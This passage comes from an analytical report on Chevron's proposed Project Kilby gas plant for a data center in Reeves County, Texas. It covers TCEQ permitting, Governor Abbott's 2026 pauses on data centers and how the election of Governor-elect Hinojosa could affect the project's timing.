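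Kilby's location makes this test hard to meet. According to the directions in the notice, the site is about 26 miles by road from the junction of Interstate 20 and US 285 at Pecos, in a county with very few households. A rancher with land next to the site might qualify. A Pecos resident worried about the town's air would have a weaker claim. A Texan worried about climate change would have no claim, because state law doesn't allow a contested hearing on the greenhouse gas permit.

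A judge is also limited to disputed questions about air quality that the person raised during the comment period. TCEQ's notice excludes property values, noise, traffic safety and zoning. Grid strain and groundwater use, two of the main public complaints about data centers, are not air quality questions either.

The remaining questions are mostly technical. An opponent could argue that the company underestimated its emissions, left other polluters out of its model or avoided a better pollution control because of its cost. Kilby's three large simple-cycle turbines are an obvious target because they release their hot exhaust instead of using it to make steam, so they burn more gas per unit of electricity. Energy Forge One could reply that simple-cycle turbines start faster and respond better to sudden changes in demand, which is valuable for a plant without grid backup.

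TCEQ's staff agree with the company on the main issue. According to Ecoportal, they believe the emissions would not break air protection rules or pose a significant risk to health or the environment. Energy Forge One bases its case on its two catalysts and its claim that its other equipment meets the state's control standard.

TCEQ's rules allow one more round of argument before the vote. The staff, the applicant and the agency's public interest counsel had until 23 days before the meeting, November 23, to respond in writing to hearing requests. The people who made the requests have until nine days before it, December 7, to reply. The counsel is an office inside TCEQ that represents the public and takes its own position, so its recommendation will be a useful indication of how serious any challenge is.

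### What the commissioners can do on December 16

The agenda item is the application for all three permits. If anyone has requested a hearing, the commissioners must first decide whether any of the requests is valid. If they reject them all, they can issue the permits at the same meeting.

The commissioners seem most likely to deny a hearing request from a remote part of Reeves County, judging by how they treated Fermi. Fermi's plant is also a very large gas project for a data center. It faced stronger local opposition, and the public interest counsel recommended granting hearings, but the commissioners denied the requests, according to Public Citizen. The group's campaign director, Kathryn Guerra, called the agency's public participation process "a performative sham". Public Citizen is a committed opponent, but the vote is a matter of record.

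If the commissioners issue the permits, Energy Forge One can begin building the turbines. Opponents can ask for a rehearing and then sue in state court, but construction can continue unless a court orders a halt. Chevron's lenders might still worry about a lawsuit, because such cases can last for years. The December 16 agenda, for example, also includes a settlement over a Guadalupe River water permit that TCEQ issued in 2020 after a contested hearing.

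The permits would not force Chevron to invest. A PSD permit generally lapses if construction does not start within 18 months, though the agency can extend that period. If the permits are issued on December 16, Chevron would have until June 2028 to start construction without an extension, but starting that late would make it almost impossible to deliver power in 2028.

The commissioners could also refuse the permits, though this is the least likely result. Texas law requires them to grant an air permit if the plant would use the best available controls and there is no indication that its emissions would harm health or property. After a favorable staff review, they would need evidence to justify the opposite finding. If refused, Energy Forge One could sue or submit a revised application, which would probably require a new round of public notices.

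They might put the item off to a later meeting. That would delay Chevron by weeks at first, but with so little of the year left, even a short postponement would mean Chevron could not get the permit before making a decision in 2026.

### How long a contested case hearing would take

If the commissioners grant a hearing, they send the disputed questions to the State Office of Administrative Hearings, a separate agency whose judges hear cases for other state agencies. A judge there holds a preliminary hearing to decide who the parties are and set a schedule. The parties exchange documents, question each other's experts and present evidence, much as in a civil trial without a jury. The judge then sends the commissioners a proposal for decision, recommending that they grant, change or deny the permit.

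A 2015 state law requires the judge to deliver the proposal within 180 days of the preliminary hearing, or sooner if the commissioners set an earlier date. The parties can agree to extend the deadline with the judge's approval, and the judge can extend it without their agreement if keeping it would deny someone a fair hearing.

The judge's deadline runs from the preliminary hearing, not from the commissioners' vote. TCEQ must first give notice of that hearing, which would take a month or more. If the hearing took place in late January 2027, the judge's proposal would be due in late July. The parties could then file objections, and the commissioners would need to schedule another vote. A reasonable estimate for a final decision is late summer or autumn of 2027. According to Public Citizen, the 18 proposals that reached the commissioners in 2025 came from hearings they had granted in 2023 and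 2024, so expecting a much faster decision would be optimistic.

The same law favors the applicant by treating the application, the draft permit and the staff's preliminary decision together as enough evidence that the plant meets the legal requirements, unless an opponent produces contrary evidence. Public Citizen points out that opponents often need a lawyer and expert witnesses. Even if the judge sides with the opponents, the commissioners don't have to follow the recommendation. Only one of the judges' 18 proposals in 2025 recommended denying a permit, and the commissioners followed it.

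The main danger of a hearing for Chevron is delay, which a settlement could shorten. Energy Forge One might offer air monitoring, lower emission limits or money to a neighbor who agrees to withdraw. Once the last opponent withdraws, the case can go back to TCEQ for a decision without a trial. A landowner with a valid hearing request has considerable bargaining power, because delaying a $7 billion plant by several months would cost far more than most settlements.

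### What Chevron can build before it has the permit

The early earthworks that Semafor reported in October may have been legal. Federal rules forbid a company to "begin actual construction" of a major new source without its PSD permit. The ban covers permanent physical work on the equipment that will produce emissions, such as laying turbine foundations, installing underground pipework or building permanent storage structures. Without the permit, companies can generally still clear and level land, bring in temporary offices and store equipment.

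Earthworks could count as either preparation or construction. Grading a site so that trucks can reach it is preparation, but digging and pouring the base for a turbine is construction. Stan's summary of the Semafor article does not give enough detail to tell which kind of work was done, or whether it was for the power plant at all. According to California Insider, the plant would stand on a 2,000-acre Microsoft campus, so the work may have been for the data center, which also needs level ground.

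In September 2025 the EPA announced plans to loosen the rule by letting developers without a permit start on the parts of a project that produce no emissions. That might allow early work on office buildings or the data center itself, but turbine foundations would still have to wait for the permit.

A company that prepares a site early does so at its own risk, and the agency does not count the money already spent in the company's favor when deciding on the permit. Chevron can also continue with engineering, order parts and have turbines manufactured elsewhere, because the construction ban applies to work on the site. But without the permit, it cannot lawfully install even the 12 smaller turbines it plans to start the plant with.

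## The governor's two pauses and which projects they stopped

Project Kilby could go ahead under the first of Governor Abbott's two orders on data centers, but the second kept it from getting its permits. On August 3, 2026, he told the state's electricity agencies to stop approving new data center connections to the grid. On September 21, he told TCEQ to stop issuing permits to data center projects. TCEQ began issuing them again on November 16.

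### What Abbott ordered

Both orders were letters to agency heads. The August letter went to Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission, and Pablo Vegas, ERCOT's chief executive. In it, Abbott (2026) called for a "comprehensive verification and audit" of every data center in ERCOT's connection process "before any additional data centers are approved to move forward". The agencies had to deny a connection to any project that did not comply.

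The September letter went to Kelly Keel, then TCEQ's executive director. The Gilmer Mirror's *Gov. Greg Abbott broadens moratorium on data center approvals* (2026), a reprint of a Texas Tribune article, quotes the letter's central instruction: "TCEQ will issue no permits sought by data center projects."

| | Grid-connection pause | Permit freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 3, 2026 | September 21, 2026 |
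| Sent to | Public Utility Commission and ERCOT | TCEQ |
| What had to stop | Approval of new data center connections to the ERCOT grid | Permits for data center projects |
| Stated reason | Too many requests for power, and data centers that ignored a state survey | State agencies needed the audit information before deciding |
| Not covered | Operating data centers, projects with on-site power and no grid connection, areas outside ERCOT | Projects that already had their permits |
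| Condition for ending | ERCOT and the commission complete the audit | ERCOT and the Texas Water Development Board complete their audits |
| Status on December 6 | Apparently still in force | Ended on November 16 |

In the August letter, Abbott cited no law that allows a governor to halt grid connections. He mentioned the General Appropriations Act, the state budget law, because some data centers had not answered a survey of their water and power use that the utility commission carried out under that law.

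The commission has some powers over large users. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, requires users of 75 megawatts or more to disclose information and to cut consumption in some circumstances, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. But Gleeson had written to Abbott on July 17 asking that the legislature give the agencies more authority over the industry, so the commission evidently thought its existing powers were too limited for what the governor wanted.

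The permit freeze would have been harder to defend in court if it had lasted longer. The legal test for an air permit covers pollution controls and emissions, not a project's tax breaks or its demand on the grid. Yet Abbott required TCEQ to use the audit information in its permitting decisions, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Gov. Abbott Orders Halt to Texas Data Center Permits Pending State Audits* (2026). TCEQ could delay Kilby while it waited for the audits, but it probably could not use their contents as grounds to refuse the permit. A company could have sued to force a decision, though the case would probably have outlasted the eight-week freeze.

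### Why the second order covered Kilby and the first did not

The only penalty in the August letter was denial of a grid connection. Chevron does not plan to connect Kilby to the grid until 2030–31, so a pause of a few months would have made little difference even if the company had already applied to ERCOT.

Abbott treated on-site power as part of the solution. He told ERCOT and the commission to ask each data center about its efforts to build its own generation "or other measures to reduce demand on the ERCOT grid". This made sense given the problem he described. ERCOT had requests for about 474 gigawatts of new connections, more than five times the grid's record peak demand, with about 90 percent of them from data centers. A plant like Kilby would add nothing to demand on the grid in its first years.

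The letter ordering the August pause applied only to projects seeking a grid connection, but the governor's publicity made the pause sound broader. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) states in its subtitle that the audit had to be finished "Before Any Data Center Project Moves Forward".

The pause applied to every data center in ERCOT's queue, whatever its type or size, as the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) explains. ERCOT postponed "Batch Zero", its first attempt to study many large connection requests together. About 300 large data centers could face delays, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). Data centers already running could keep operating, the law firm Linklaters told its clients.

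The Texas Tribune (2026) noted on the day of the August order that the order did not cover projects with their own power or projects in parts of Texas outside the ERCOT grid, such as El Paso and much of the Panhandle.

The September order covered both, because their gas plants need TCEQ air permits too. The Tribune's reporter thought Abbott wanted to stop developers from avoiding the ERCOT audit by generating their own power.

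Kilby's air permit clearly fits Abbott's instruction to TCEQ that no agency should proceed with "regulatory approvals related to data centers", because the plant's only customer is a data center. His other phrase, "permits sought by data center projects", left some room for argument. The company applying for Kilby's permits, Energy Forge One, would own a power plant and not a data center. Chevron might have claimed that Kilby was exempt if the phrase meant only permits that a data center's owner applies for.

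TCEQ seems to have followed the broader wording. Cleanview, which tracks power projects, checks the state's air permit database daily. In *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, Thomas (2026) wrote that for almost two months his team saw no new permits for gas plants meant to power data centers.

### The audits

Abbott tied both orders to the same ERCOT audit, in which each data center seeking a connection had to answer questions on five subjects:

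- **Public money:** every tax break, grant or other public subsidy it received or expected.
- **Electricity:** its expected annual and peak consumption, and any generation it was building or buying for itself.
- **Water:** how much it would use, where the water would come from and how it would cool its equipment.
- **Neighbors:** what it would do about noise, light, traffic and emergencies, and how far it would stand from nearby property.
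- **Ownership:** who owned and controlled the project.

The state had trouble getting this kind of information before. Only 28 of 377 companies had answered the utility commission's survey, according to The Texas Tribune. As few as 28 percent of data centers responded to a separate survey by the Water Development Board, which plans the state's future water supply. On September 14, Abbott ordered the board to penalize data centers that did not report their water use and to work with ERCOT and the commission on the audit.

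The threat of losing a grid connection was more effective. On November 5, ERCOT told the commission that 93 percent of 465 projects, or about 430, had responded. ERCOT considered this enough for "a statistically meaningful analysis for the final report", according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a reprint of Foxhall's November article for the Tribune.

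That is a lower standard than the one in Abbott's August letter, which asked for a check of every project and denial for any that failed to cooperate. Three months after the order, 93 percent of projects had responded, but more than 30 had not. The figures also do not show how thoroughly ERCOT checked the answers it received, which is what "verification" would normally mean.

In August, neither ERCOT nor the commission had announced a timeline for the audit, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas halts power grid connections for new data centers*. ERCOT now plans to report its full findings to the commission on December 10, and the commission plans to discuss them on December 17. TCEQ's commissioners are due to consider Kilby on December 16, so they could have the findings for six days before they vote.

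ERCOT's audit may provide little or no information about Kilby, because it covers data centers seeking a grid connection and it is unclear whether anyone has applied for one for the Pecos site. The permit freeze as a whole has the same limitation, since Abbott stopped permits for plants that would run without the grid until ERCOT had finished studying projects that would connect to it.

### What TCEQ did during the freeze

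TCEQ continued to process data center applications after the September order. FracTracker, an oil and gas watchdog group, searched the agency's records with Public Citizen and found 35 permitting actions for data center projects in about four weeks. TCEQ had fast-tracked or assigned engineers to 14 applications, approved stormwater coverage for 11 projects, certified emissions estimates for seven and issued public notices for three, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (2026), a reprint of an Inside Climate News article.

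On September 22, the day after Abbott's letter, TCEQ mailed notices of preliminary approval to three gas power projects: NRG's Prairie Energy Center, VoltaGrid's ABI-1 plant and the power plant for Nexus's data center in Hubbard. Kilby was not among them because TCEQ had issued its preliminary decision on Kilby by early June.

Abbott's press secretary, Andrew Mahaleris, replied, "No permits have been approved." He said the pause applied to approving permits, not processing them. Both sides were right about the three gas plants, because a preliminary approval only opens a draft permit to public comment, and the company still cannot build anything that needs the permit. Some of the work may also have been finished before the order, since the state's preliminary determination for VoltaGrid's larger plant, which Thomas links to, has September 18 in its file name.

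Mahaleris's statement is harder to reconcile with the 11 stormwater approvals. A builder who clears a large site needs state authorization for muddy runoff, which Texas grants by adding the site to an existing general permit. So in a narrow sense, TCEQ had not approved a new permit. But it had given data center developers permission they needed for construction, including at Crusoe's campus in Abilene, even though Abbott had told it not to move forward with approvals of any kind.

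TCEQ told Foxhall (2026), in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*, that it was complying with the directive. But it also said it had suspended the construction permits in question, and it then shut down its entire automated electronic filing system. Applicants had to submit paper forms for staff to review. Most likely, the system had been granting stormwater coverage automatically, with nobody checking whether the site was for a data center. That would also explain Mahaleris's careful assurance that TCEQ had taken no "proactive actions" to approve permits.

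TCEQ described a stricter freeze than the governor's office did. Its interim executive director, Steven Schar, wrote to Abbott on October 19 that staff were still screening applications to see which ones the order covered, and that the agency had paused the covered applications. Mahaleris had said that processing could continue. A company with a pending application could reasonably have been unsure whether TCEQ was still processing it.

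TCEQ staff probably kept processing Kilby's application during the freeze, since its place on the December agenda suggests that they had mailed their answers to public comments by about October 21. The freeze may therefore have delayed Kilby by less than its full eight weeks. If TCEQ had been ready to put Kilby before the commissioners in October or early November, the order delayed it by a few weeks. If staff were still answering comments in mid-October, the order may have caused almost no delay.

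The stormwater dispute matters less for Kilby because earthworks had begun by October 1. If the work needed stormwater coverage, the builder had presumably obtained it before the order or while TCEQ's system was still granting it.

### How the freeze ended

On Friday, November 13, ten days after Abbott lost reelection, his office notified TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information about the effects of data centers on nearby communities. Mesa (2026) reported in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* that TCEQ was issuing permits again by the following Monday.

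The audit was still incomplete. ERCOT had yet to analyze the responses and write its report, and community effects were only one of the subjects Abbott had asked about. The notice, as the Tribune described it, also did not mention the Water Development Board, whose audit was part of the original condition.

Abbott's September letter partly supports both sides of the argument over whether he kept to his own terms. He wrote that data centers had to "complete the ERCOT and TWDB audits" before TCEQ would issue permits, and that TCEQ had to wait until ERCOT "completes its review". By that standard he ended the freeze almost a month early. But he also wrote that agencies should not approve anything "until this information is acquired", and by November 13 ERCOT had acquired most of it. That wording covered the information sought by all three agencies, though, so the governor's office would need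 to show that the water data had been acquired too.

Abbott had justified the freeze by saying that TCEQ needed to consider the audit information when it decided on permits. But TCEQ resumed permitting more than three weeks before ERCOT was due to report. Unless ERCOT shared its raw data privately, TCEQ issued its first permits without that information.

Kathryn Guerra of Public Citizen similarly complained that TCEQ had neither shared the results with communities nor explained how it would use them. The group also accused the agency of restarting without telling the public, and called on the commissioners to resign. Guerra's complaint about the missing results is much stronger than her claim that TCEQ's leaders had acted "unilaterally", which went too far because the governor's office had told them that ERCOT's information was ready.

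TCEQ did not answer that complaint directly. Its spokesperson, Laura Lopez, said the agency had "resumed its normal permit review process" and would evaluate applications under state and federal law. This probably describes TCEQ's legal duty correctly. It also suggests the audits would make little difference to the permits, because normal air permit review has no obvious place for information about tax breaks or demand on the grid.

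The accounts of the November restart cover only environmental permits, and ERCOT's pause on new data center connections appears to have continued. Data centers with their own gas plants could again get the approvals they needed, while those that wanted to use the grid had to wait. This was the reverse of the situation in August.

### The permits that followed

Once TCEQ could issue permits, it approved 2.9 gigawatts of new on-site gas plants for data centers in a few days, by November 18, according to Thomas. That is slightly more than the capacity Microsoft has contracted from Kilby.

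The best-known of these permits went to SpaceX for a data center campus outside Brownsville, near the Mexican border. It allows 35 mobile gas turbines with a combined capacity of about 750 megawatts and eight permanent GE turbines that would eventually replace them. The 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026) found in the application that SpaceX had kept its proposed nitrogen oxide emissions 1.14 tons below a federal permit threshold. Kilby cannot stay below that threshold because its emissions would be much larger.

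SpaceX had also started installing the temporary turbines before it had the permit, according to Cleanview's analysis of satellite images. The only work reported at Chevron's Pecos site is early earthmoving.

VoltaGrid, whose plant would power a large OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, was still waiting for its main permit on November 18. It already had a permit for 210 gas engines, but these would supply less than half of the power the campus needs.

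| Project | Permit it already had before the freeze | Permit it was seeking | Status on November 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, Brownsville | – | About 750 MW of mobile turbines, then eight permanent ones | Issued |
| VoltaGrid, Shackelford County | 709 MW | 2.6 GW, replacing the first permit | Pending |
| Nexus, Hubbard | About 490 MW | Up to 5.2 GW | Pending |
| Kilby, Reeves County | – | About 2.7 GW | Pending; on the December 16 agenda by November 20 |

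The freeze might delay VoltaGrid's larger permit, which was at a late stage of review, by a few weeks at most. Before Abbott's order, TCEQ had estimated that it would issue the permit on December 15, and Thomas still expected VoltaGrid to have it before Abbott leaves office on January 19. Kilby's staff review was further along than VoltaGrid's in September, but its permits now need a vote of the commissioners.

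VoltaGrid and Nexus could also start building under the smaller permits they already held. Thomas reported that construction at Hubbard was well under way, although the Nexus permit covered less than a third of the 1.6 gigawatts planned for Anthropic, which will use the campus. Chevron could not do the same at Kilby because it had applied for the whole plant in one package.

Thomas's team counted 38 pending permits for on-site gas plants at data centers. It expected TCEQ to approve 6 to 10 gigawatts of new capacity before the next governor, who has promised a longer pause, takes office. Kilby alone would be more than a quarter of that. Developers already had permits for another 24 gigawatts, but only about 3 gigawatts of on-site capacity was operating or under construction. Many of the remaining permitted projects have no customer. Kilby has had one since June but is still waiting for its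 air permit.

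## Why data centers became an election issue in Texas, and what the November result changed

Gina Hinojosa, a Democratic state representative from Austin, defeated Greg Abbott on November 3, 2026. She had promised to stop new data center permits until the legislature passed protections for residents, and she takes office on January 19, 2027. If Kilby has its air permit by then, she will have few ways to revoke it. If the application is still pending, she could try to delay it for much longer than Abbott did.

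### Abbott's change of position

Abbott had helped bring the industry to Texas. In 2015 he signed House Bill 2712, which gave large data center projects a 20-year exemption from sales tax on eligible purchases, as Mesa recounts. In November 2025, at an event with Google executives announcing a $40 billion investment, he called the state the "epicenter of AI development". By spring 2026, only Virginia had more operating data centers, according to a Pew study cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026).

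Governor Abbott publicly changed his position on data centers on June 10, 2026, when he wrote to the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT with ideas for the 2027 legislature. He wanted new data centers to add generation to the grid, pay for their own connections, recirculate their cooling water and report their electricity and water use each year, according to FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*. He also asked lawmakers to repeal the tax exemption he had signed. The political scientist Cal Jillson told FOX 4 that Abbott would win easily and was trying to protect weaker Republicans further down the ballot.

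At a campaign stop on June 30, Abbott said data centers had to "bring their own power, use their own water", according to FOX 26 Houston's *Hinojosa urges Gov. Abbott to pause new data centers until lawmakers act*. Kilby fits that description well, with its own turbines and brackish groundwater. But Abbott also wanted to ban data centers from "rural Texas neighborhoods", a phrase Gina Hinojosa called "doublespeak" in an interview excerpted in her campaign's *Hinojosa Calls for Data Center Moratorium Until Abbott Convenes Legislature* (2026). It is hard to say whether a site in the Reeves County desert would have counted as a rural neighborhood.

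The Texas legislature meets in regular session only every other year, and only the governor can call it back in between. Critics pressed Abbott to call a special session in July, but he wanted major changes to wait for 2027 (Webb, 2026, *Texas data center critics push for special session*). He kept that position after his August pause (Towery, 2026, *Abbott Won’t Commit to Special Session on Data Centers*), so his main way to act before the election was through letters to state agencies.

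### Why the queue overstates what Texas will build

By May 2026, ERCOT had received 519 requests from large electricity users in two years, compared with 24 in the year before that, according to *A data center boom is coming to Texas. See where they're going* (Foxhall, Mahajan and Ford, 2026). The large projects seeking connections could need a total of 438,595 megawatts, roughly a third of all the power generation in the United States. That total had reached about 474,000 megawatts by the time Abbott issued his order in August.

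Texas will not build anything close to that. ERCOT says some of the projects will never happen, and in June its board changed how it reviews requests, partly to get a more realistic forecast. Speculators have been buying land and proposing projects alongside companies that have customers. A developer can also ask to connect at several sites and build at only one. Foxhall and colleagues could identify 248 planned data center projects in the state, about half the number that ERCOT later audited, though secrecy may explain part of the difference.

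The turbine shortage is another limit. Data centers in ERCOT's queue were asking for more than four times the power that all the gas turbines GE Vernova had under contract could supply.

However, building even a tenth of the queue would strain the grid, because it would add demand equal to more than half of the grid's record peak. ERCOT warned in April that power demand could quadruple by 2032, as population growth and oil production add to the demand from data centers.

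Households worry about their electricity bills. Wholesale prices rise when supply is tight, and Texas spreads the cost of new transmission lines across the users of its grid. An off-grid plant like Kilby would not directly raise either, although it would burn gas that other power plants might have bought. Data centers' water use was harder to quantify because most of them had ignored the state's surveys.

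### Local opposition and the polls

Rural residents had few ways to stop a project. Texas counties have no zoning authority, and many developers chose sites outside city limits. Hill County imposed a moratorium in May 2026, but developers sued, and the county withdrew it within weeks. When Angelina County residents objected to a data center outside Lufkin, Judge Keith Wright, the county's top official, told them the county could not stop one: "The Texas legislators have consciously limited what we can do."

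Cities do have zoning powers. San Marcos became the first in Texas to use them to ban data centers and promptly faced a challenge from Republican state senator Paul Bettencourt, according to *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge* (Hallas, 2026).

Some of the opposition came from Abbott's own party. In March, Republican activist Rena Schroeder proposed a data center ban at a precinct meeting in Falls County. Others there insisted on asking only for regulation, and she left the party, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in May. By late July, Republican state senators were backing away from tax breaks they had voted for (Blankley, 2026, *Texas Senators backtrack on voting for bill enabling rapid data center expansion*).

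The polls in this table include several that Kearney and Crooks (2026) collected in *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*, a Reuters article:

| Poll in 2026 | People asked | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | Americans | 7 in 10 opposed an AI data center in their area | Mesa |
| University of Texas, August | 1,200 registered Texas voters | 57% opposed one in their community; 30% supported it | Bickerton |
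| University of Houston, October | Likely Texas voters | 79% supported limits on the number built | Kearney and Crooks |
| Reuters/Ipsos, early November | Registered voters | 42% called limiting construction very important or their top issue | Kearney and Crooks |
| NBC exit poll, November 3 | Voters nationwide | 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress | Mesa |

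The two Texas polls measure opinion of data centers, not how much the issue affected anyone's vote. The August poll also showed Abbott ahead of Hinojosa despite the industry's unpopularity.

### The argument over the pauses

President Trump objected to Abbott's August pause, saying in an interview published on August 7 that data centers "could be bigger than oil" for Texas (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Abbott's press secretary replied that "unprecedented" growth in electricity demand could endanger the grid (Webb, 2026, *Trump calls Texas’ data center crackdown a ‘mistake’*). Data centers could connect faster than companies can build power plants and transmission lines, and when demand exceeds supply, a grid operator has to cut customers off.

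Trump later said that data centers were not taking power from the grid because "they're making their own power plants", according to Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026). That is true of Kilby, but most planned data center capacity in Texas was waiting for a grid connection.

The same day, Abbott blamed the companies for their own unpopularity, telling ABC News that they had "dug their own grave" (Lichtenberg, 2026). According to The Daily Signal's *Texas Governor’s Race Could Hinge on Data Center Debate*, his campaign argued that regulators would refuse grid connections to projects that failed to meet his standards, and that he would then work with the legislature to write those standards into law.

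Cobler (2026) reported in *Data center audit lacks specifics* that industry leaders praised the August audit, while policy watchers doubted it would slow construction much. Gina Hinojosa took the praise as a sign that the plan was harmless to the industry. "Guidelines from the governor aren't laws", she said in her campaign's *Hinojosa on Data Center Companies Supporting Abbott’s Data Center Plan* (2026). Her criticism became less convincing in September, when Abbott also stopped the permits. Her point about the law was still sound, but it would apply equally to a moratorium she ordered herself.

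The economic cost is difficult to measure. Kearney and Crooks wrote that Abbott's reversal had jeopardized tens of billions of dollars of planned projects and left developers unsure whether they would recover hundreds of millions in grid deposits. Yet The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026) reports that the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said after the election its members would keep building. Developers may have paused some Texas projects without giving up on building in the state.

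### The November result

Democrats won every statewide race, including those for lieutenant governor and attorney general (Klibanoff, 2026, *Democrats seize power in Texas, ending decades of GOP dominance*). They also won a US Senate seat. They took control of the Texas House for the first time in decades, while Republicans kept the Texas Senate (Evans, 2026, *Texas election results*).

Data centers helped Hinojosa, but they probably do not explain a result this broad. Martin and Baddour (2026), in *Democrats’ Victory in Texas Raises Potential for Environmental Reform*, attributed the result partly to public anger over the building boom. However, Democrats made large gains across the country that night. Klibanoff (2026), in *How Texas Democrats pulled off their historic election upset*, reported that half of Texas voters had known nothing about the party's other statewide candidates. Those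 candidates won too, so many people must have voted for the party rather than for a candidate's position on data centers.

Developers had reason to take the issue seriously, whatever its exact effect. Voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers the same day, and 40 went against the industry.

### What Hinojosa has promised

Hinojosa has described her moratorium in slightly different ways, and the differences affect how long it would last:

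| When | What would stop | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | Data centers, by Abbott's emergency order | The legislature meets |
| October 22 | All data center approvals | The legislature passes laws to protect Texans |
| Days before the election | "Any new permits" | "We pass those laws" |

The July version would now have no effect, because the legislature convenes on January 12, a week before she takes office. Her later statements tie the end of the moratorium to new laws. If she keeps to them, it could last for months, with no fixed end date if the two chambers could not agree.

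"Any new permits" would most naturally include applications that TCEQ has received but not yet approved. Kilby's applications would be among them unless the commissioners issue its permits before January 19. She has not promised to cancel permits already issued.

She wants laws that would make developers hire licensed union workers and prove that households would not pay more for electricity or water. She would also ban nondisclosure agreements, end subsidies and make data center water contracts unenforceable if they threatened a community's supply. She wants communities to help decide "if and how" data centers come. In an interview that Reece (2026) transcribed in *Post-election data centers*, she called this her policy priority because different parts of Texas have different needs. Reece, a supporter who wants more data centers, expected her approach to be thoughtful and did not think she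 would shut down everything under construction.

Since winning, she has tried to reassure businesses. She told CNN that she did not hate data centers, only "the way they are taking advantage of Texas". On November 19, she told Bret Baier of Fox News that she would be glad to work with Elon Musk if Texans gained from it. During the campaign, Musk had put about $224 million into the state's politics, mostly to help the Republican candidate for the US Senate. He also runs SpaceX, whose data center near Brownsville received one of the first air permits after the freeze.

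In the post-election remarks that Mesa quotes, she neither repeats nor withdraws her promise of a moratorium. The remarks leave room for exceptions or a negotiated deal, but TCEQ's rush of permits in November may have made a deal harder to reach. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen expected the rush to lead other Democrats to press her harder to be firm with developers.

### What the governor can do from January 19

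A Texas governor has less control over state agencies than a president has over most federal departments. TCEQ's three commissioners serve six-year terms, and Abbott appointed all of them. Hinojosa cannot dismiss them, because the state constitution lets governors remove only their own appointees, and only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present.

She can name a different commissioner as chair on her first day. The chair influences how the agency works but has only one of three votes. The commissioners' terms are staggered, so her first vacancy would normally come at the end of August 2027, unless a commissioner resigns or is already serving past the end of a term. Her nominee would then need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. Since Republicans hold at least 16 of the 31 seats, she would need at least six of their votes if every senator took part.

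That makes a letter like Abbott's her fastest option. She can rescind or replace his directives, but she would be writing to commissioners he appointed. They might comply anyway, because the governor can veto individual items in the state budget, including TCEQ's. They could also answer that state law requires them to keep deciding applications.

An emergency order might be harder for them to refuse. Hinojosa argued in July that the governor had the "sole unique authority" to issue one and call a special session, according to Courier Texas. Under the Texas Disaster Act, a governor's orders have the force of law once the governor has declared a disaster. Developers would almost certainly ask a court whether building data centers counts as a disaster. The new attorney general, also a Democrat, would normally defend the state.

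**Pending applications** would be the most exposed to a new freeze, which could stop TCEQ from deciding them. A freeze from January 19 until new laws took effect on September 1 would last more than seven months, about four times as long as Abbott's. That would give a company much more time to persuade a court to order a decision.

Issued permits would be much safer. TCEQ can revoke one for reasons such as serious violations or false information in the application, but not because a new governor opposes data centers. It must first give the holder notice and a chance to respond.

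The change of governor could still affect a recently issued permit only during the rehearing period. After the commissioners sign a decision, opponents generally have 25 days to request a rehearing, and the commissioners have 55 days from signing to act on the request, unless they extend the time. If they signed Kilby's permits on December 16, the 55 days would end on February 9, three weeks after Hinojosa takes office. She could have chosen a new chair by then, but the same three commissioners would probably be voting.

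### What needs a new law

The regular session runs from January 12 to May 31, 2027. Most bills that pass would take effect on September 1, although a two-thirds vote in both chambers can make a law take effect immediately. Lawmakers generally cannot pass bills in the first 60 days unless the governor has declared the subject an emergency. Hinojosa could declare data centers an emergency soon after taking office, which would allow a vote before mid-March.

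Her larger difficulty is the Republican Senate. The new lieutenant governor will preside over it, but much of that office's power over committees and the order of business comes from rules the senators adopt. The Republican majority could change those rules before it considered any data center bill.

Repealing the sales-tax exemption has the best chance of passing. Abbott supported it, and 23 senators, including Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the finance committee, back a repeal bill. If all 23 returned and voted for it, the bill would have more than the 21 Senate votes needed to take effect immediately. A union-labor requirement is much less likely to pass a Republican chamber.

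Most of these proposals concern data centers, and their effect on a plant that supplies one off the grid would depend on how lawmakers defined a data center project:

| Proposal | Likely effect on an on-site power plant |
|---|---|
| Moratorium on new permits | Would stop an unissued air permit if it covered plants built for data centers |
| Repeal of the sales-tax exemption | Would mainly raise the data center's costs |
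| Licensed union labor | Could raise construction costs if the law covered the power plant |
| Proof that households will not pay more | Easier to provide while the plant is off the grid |
| Limits on water contracts | Could affect both the plant and the data center |
| Local say over sites | Could block a new plant if the law covered its site |
| Abbott's proposal that data centers add generation to the grid | Could create pressure to connect an off-grid plant sooner |

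Microsoft would bear most of the cost of the tax repeal at Kilby. The repeal would not cancel Energy Forge One's school-tax agreement, which comes from a different law. Hinojosa might oppose similar agreements in the future because she promised to end subsidies, but the state has already signed this one, and constitutional limits on interfering with contracts would make it hard to undo.

The Texas constitution also prohibits retroactive laws, so legislators would find it easier to apply new rules on sites or construction labor to projects that do not yet have permits. They would have more freedom to regulate how existing plants and data centers operate, for example by requiring annual reports on water use.

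## Deciding now or waiting: schedule, cost and the part politics played

Chevron could commit to Kilby before TCEQ issues the air permit, commit money in stages, commit once it has the permit, or wait until Hinojosa and the new legislature have settled the rules for data centers. Most developers commit once they have the permit, and Chevron would probably do best to do the same if the commissioners approve Kilby on December 16.

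### Committing before the permit

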